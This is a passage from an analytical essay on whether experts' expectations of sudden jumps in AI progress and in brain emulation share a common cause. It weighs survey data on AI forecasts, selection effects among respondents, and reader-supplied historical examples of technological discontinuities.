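Many of the early authors wrote about both routes. Sandberg and Bostrom wrote the emulation roadmap, Bostrom wrote *Superintelligence*, and Sandberg worked on the models of spare hardware for both routes. However, other writers on both subjects did not expect jumps on both. Christiano argued for gradual progress in AI but thought emulation could bring a big jump. Hanson expected emulations to make the economy grow much faster but argued against a decisive leap in AI. Grace may have been looking at two overlapping groups with different opinions rather than one group that expected jumps on both routes.

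Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, provide the best early survey evidence. In late 2012 and 2013 they questioned four groups and received 170 replies from about 550 people. Respondents could choose several approaches that might contribute most to machines able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. They also estimated how soon after that a machine would greatly surpass every human in most professions:

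| Group | Replies | Chose emulation | Median chance of superintelligence within 2 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI conference participants | 72 | 46% | 15% | 90% |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 | 0% | 5% | 50% |
| All respondents | 170 | 29% | 10% | 75% |

The other two groups were participants in a conference on the philosophy of AI and members of a Greek AI association. The overall figures imply that about 23% of them chose emulation. The AGI group was therefore unusually interested in emulation and also expected a faster transition, as the selection explanation predicts.

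The difference may partly reflect who answered. Bostrom and his co-author had organised or hosted the AGI group's conferences, and 65% of that group replied, compared with 29% of the most-cited authors. The most-cited authors were also older than most academics. None of the 29 who replied favoured emulation, but a sample of that size would include no supporters about 5% of the time even if 10% of such authors favoured it.

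A better test is whether the individuals who chose emulation also expected faster change. Müller and Bostrom found no relevant correlations between the approaches people chose and their predictions. They give no figures for this, and only about 49 people chose emulation, so they could easily have missed a weak connection. But the result counts against the idea that people usually held the two beliefs together.

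Even in the AGI group, the median respondent thought superintelligence within two years was unlikely. Across all groups, the mean probability was 19% and the median was 10%, which suggests that a minority gave high probabilities. Grace had noticed an expectation of a very rapid transition, which was common enough to discuss but was not the majority view in any group.

Later surveys reached far more people with no obvious connection to emulation. In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), 2,778 AI researchers each answered some of the questions. One question described an argument that if AI did nearly all research and development, feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. Of the 299 people who answered it, 9% thought the argument was "quite likely" to be broadly correct, meaning a probability above 80%, 20% gave it between 61%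 and 80%, and 71% gave it no more than 60%.

A substantial minority of ordinary AI researchers took the feedback argument seriously. Some had probably heard it from Bostrom or people he influenced, so this doesn't prove that they reached that view independently. Testing properly for selection would require knowing what people expected before they started reading and writing about superintelligence.

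The question also concerned fast continuous progress, which can occur without any jump. Suppose the pace of technology rises smoothly to ten times its old level over five years. The total progress in those years, measured at the old pace, is

5 × (10 − 1) / ln 10 ≈ 19.5 years

By the end of the period, the world would be more than 14 years ahead of the old trend, although no single advance would have put it there. So someone could agree with the argument in the survey and still expect no discontinuity. Müller and Bostrom's question about two years has the same limitation.

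Researchers' answers also depend heavily on how a survey describes the future. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, published in September 2026, presents a survey round from late 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, compared with 2047 in the 2023 round. When asked about automating every occupation, they gave a date of 2098. Since two such similar questions produced answers 56 years apart, a single question about an intelligence explosion can't measure researchers' beliefs very precisely.

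That round had a 10% response rate. It also probably included too few people from the leading AI companies, which have been publishing less in the conferences and journals that AI Impacts sampled. Some prominent people at those companies now think an explosion is possible. Jack Clark of Anthropic and Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, for example, co-wrote the paper with Hinton and Bengio. They may know more about automated research than most academics, but they also have a stake in what people believe about how powerful their companies' products will be.

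Smaller surveys of specialists don't settle the matter. METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot survey of eight experts and ten superforecasters, so replacing one or two participants could have changed its medians considerably. In a larger panel, the average expert predicted that 23% of the panel would choose a "rapid" scenario as the best match for AI in 2030. *Introducing LEAP* includes a reader's objection that this is a forecast of other people's answers, not a 23% probability of rapid progress, and the organisers changed the wording of their report in response.

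In the October 2026 Cybernews poll, 26.2% of researchers said that AI could already help create better versions of itself with little human involvement, and another 21.4% expected this within two years. Belief in a self-improvement loop is no longer confined to people who were interested in emulation. Selection could explain why the two routes appeared together in early discussions, but it explains much less of why people now expect rapid progress in AI.

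### If one of the expectations is wrong

A common cause would be needed only if progress jumped on both routes. For human-designed AI, the case for a jump still depends mostly on something researchers have not yet seen, such as a new algorithm or a much stronger feedback loop. No public model since GPT-4 has come close to ten years ahead of the trend. If AI keeps improving this way, it is no more prone to jumps than an ordinary technology, and only emulation has a special reason to jump.

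Emulation may then fail to produce a jump for a different reason. Christiano had written that the argument for a jump also made emulation itself somewhat unlikely, and Grace asked whether he meant because jumps are rare. The two ideas fit together. Jumps are rare mostly because someone finds a useful intermediate step first, and for emulation that step could be an AI that borrows from neuroscience.

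Suppose there is an 80% chance that emulation would bring a large jump if it came before human-level AI, but only a 5% chance that it will come first. The chance of a jump by this path is

0.05 × 0.8 = 4%

That is half of Sempere's base rate for technologies in general, even though emulation has an unusually good mechanism for sudden progress. These inputs are only illustrative, but the 2026 memo on emulation also predicts that AGI will come first.

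A sceptic about both jumps still has to explain why so many people expected one in AI. They may have confused fast progress with a discontinuity, or they may have had good reasons that nobody has written down clearly. AI Impacts allowed for the second possibility in 2018. It would have treated a substantial jump in recent AI progress as a sign that the popular expectation was well founded, even without a convincing explicit argument. Measurements since 2023 have not shown such a jump.

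### Is smooth progress overstated?

SilentCal suggested that Grace's puzzle came from comparing AI with the wrong technologies. He listed records such as the tallest structure, the highest speed, the largest known prime number and the amount of artificial light, and admitted that he had picked them for the purpose. He argued that in each case a fundamentally different approach eventually took over, which is also what people predict for superintelligence.

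Grace replied that the record for the tallest structure usually rose by about 10% at a time. The latest holder was about 60% taller than its predecessor from seven years earlier, equal to roughly five ordinary steps. She considered even this fairly incremental because people who expect a jump in AI seem to imagine something becoming more than 100 times better in a short time. SilentCal explained that he meant a longer history, in which steel and industry transformed building. Grace thought that, in that case, his examples mostly pointed to agriculture and industry as the two great discontinuities of the past.

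SilentCal also compared AI in 2014 to an early steam locomotive that went 4 miles an hour, much slower than a horse. But a new approach can overtake an old one without causing a jump. If a horse can run at 30 miles an hour, and locomotives start at 4 and gain 2 miles an hour each year, they catch up after 13 years. The speed record then starts rising by 2 miles an hour each year, so its rate of progress changes suddenly but its level doesn't. A jump requires something to keep the new approach out of the competition until it is already far better, as limited range did for aeroplanes crossing the Atlantic.

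Other readers supplied cases that look like jumps. Paul Crowley described a cipher called Nimbus, whose designer believed that breaking it would require trying all 2^128 keys. Less than a year after its publication, an attack broke it with 256 chosen messages and about 2^10 steps of work, a factor of 2^118 fewer. But Crowley said such collapses rarely happen to ciphers that have been around for a long time. The designer had overestimated how hard Nimbus was to break, and few people had yet tried. Such surprises seem more likely in emulation research, where few people work on some steps, than in the crowded parts of AI.

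A reader called TRIZ-Ingenieur gave the Human Genome Project as an example. Its researchers spent most of their time improving their methods, then sequenced the largest share of the genome in the final year. Steady doubling would produce the same apparent jump, because a laboratory that doubles its output every year always does more than half of its total work in its last year. Researchers could similarly scan most of a human brain in the last year or two of a project without any break in the trend of scanning speed.

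SilentCal was partly right, since AI Impacts later found large, robust jumps in some records of the kind he listed, including the height of structures. If large jumps are as common as the upper estimate of 32%, two of them need no special explanation. But this answer makes AI and emulation less unusual, and it gives no reason to think a jump on either route is more likely than the general rate. It is also less convincing if the rate is 8%, because two unconnected jumps would still be a remarkable coincidence.
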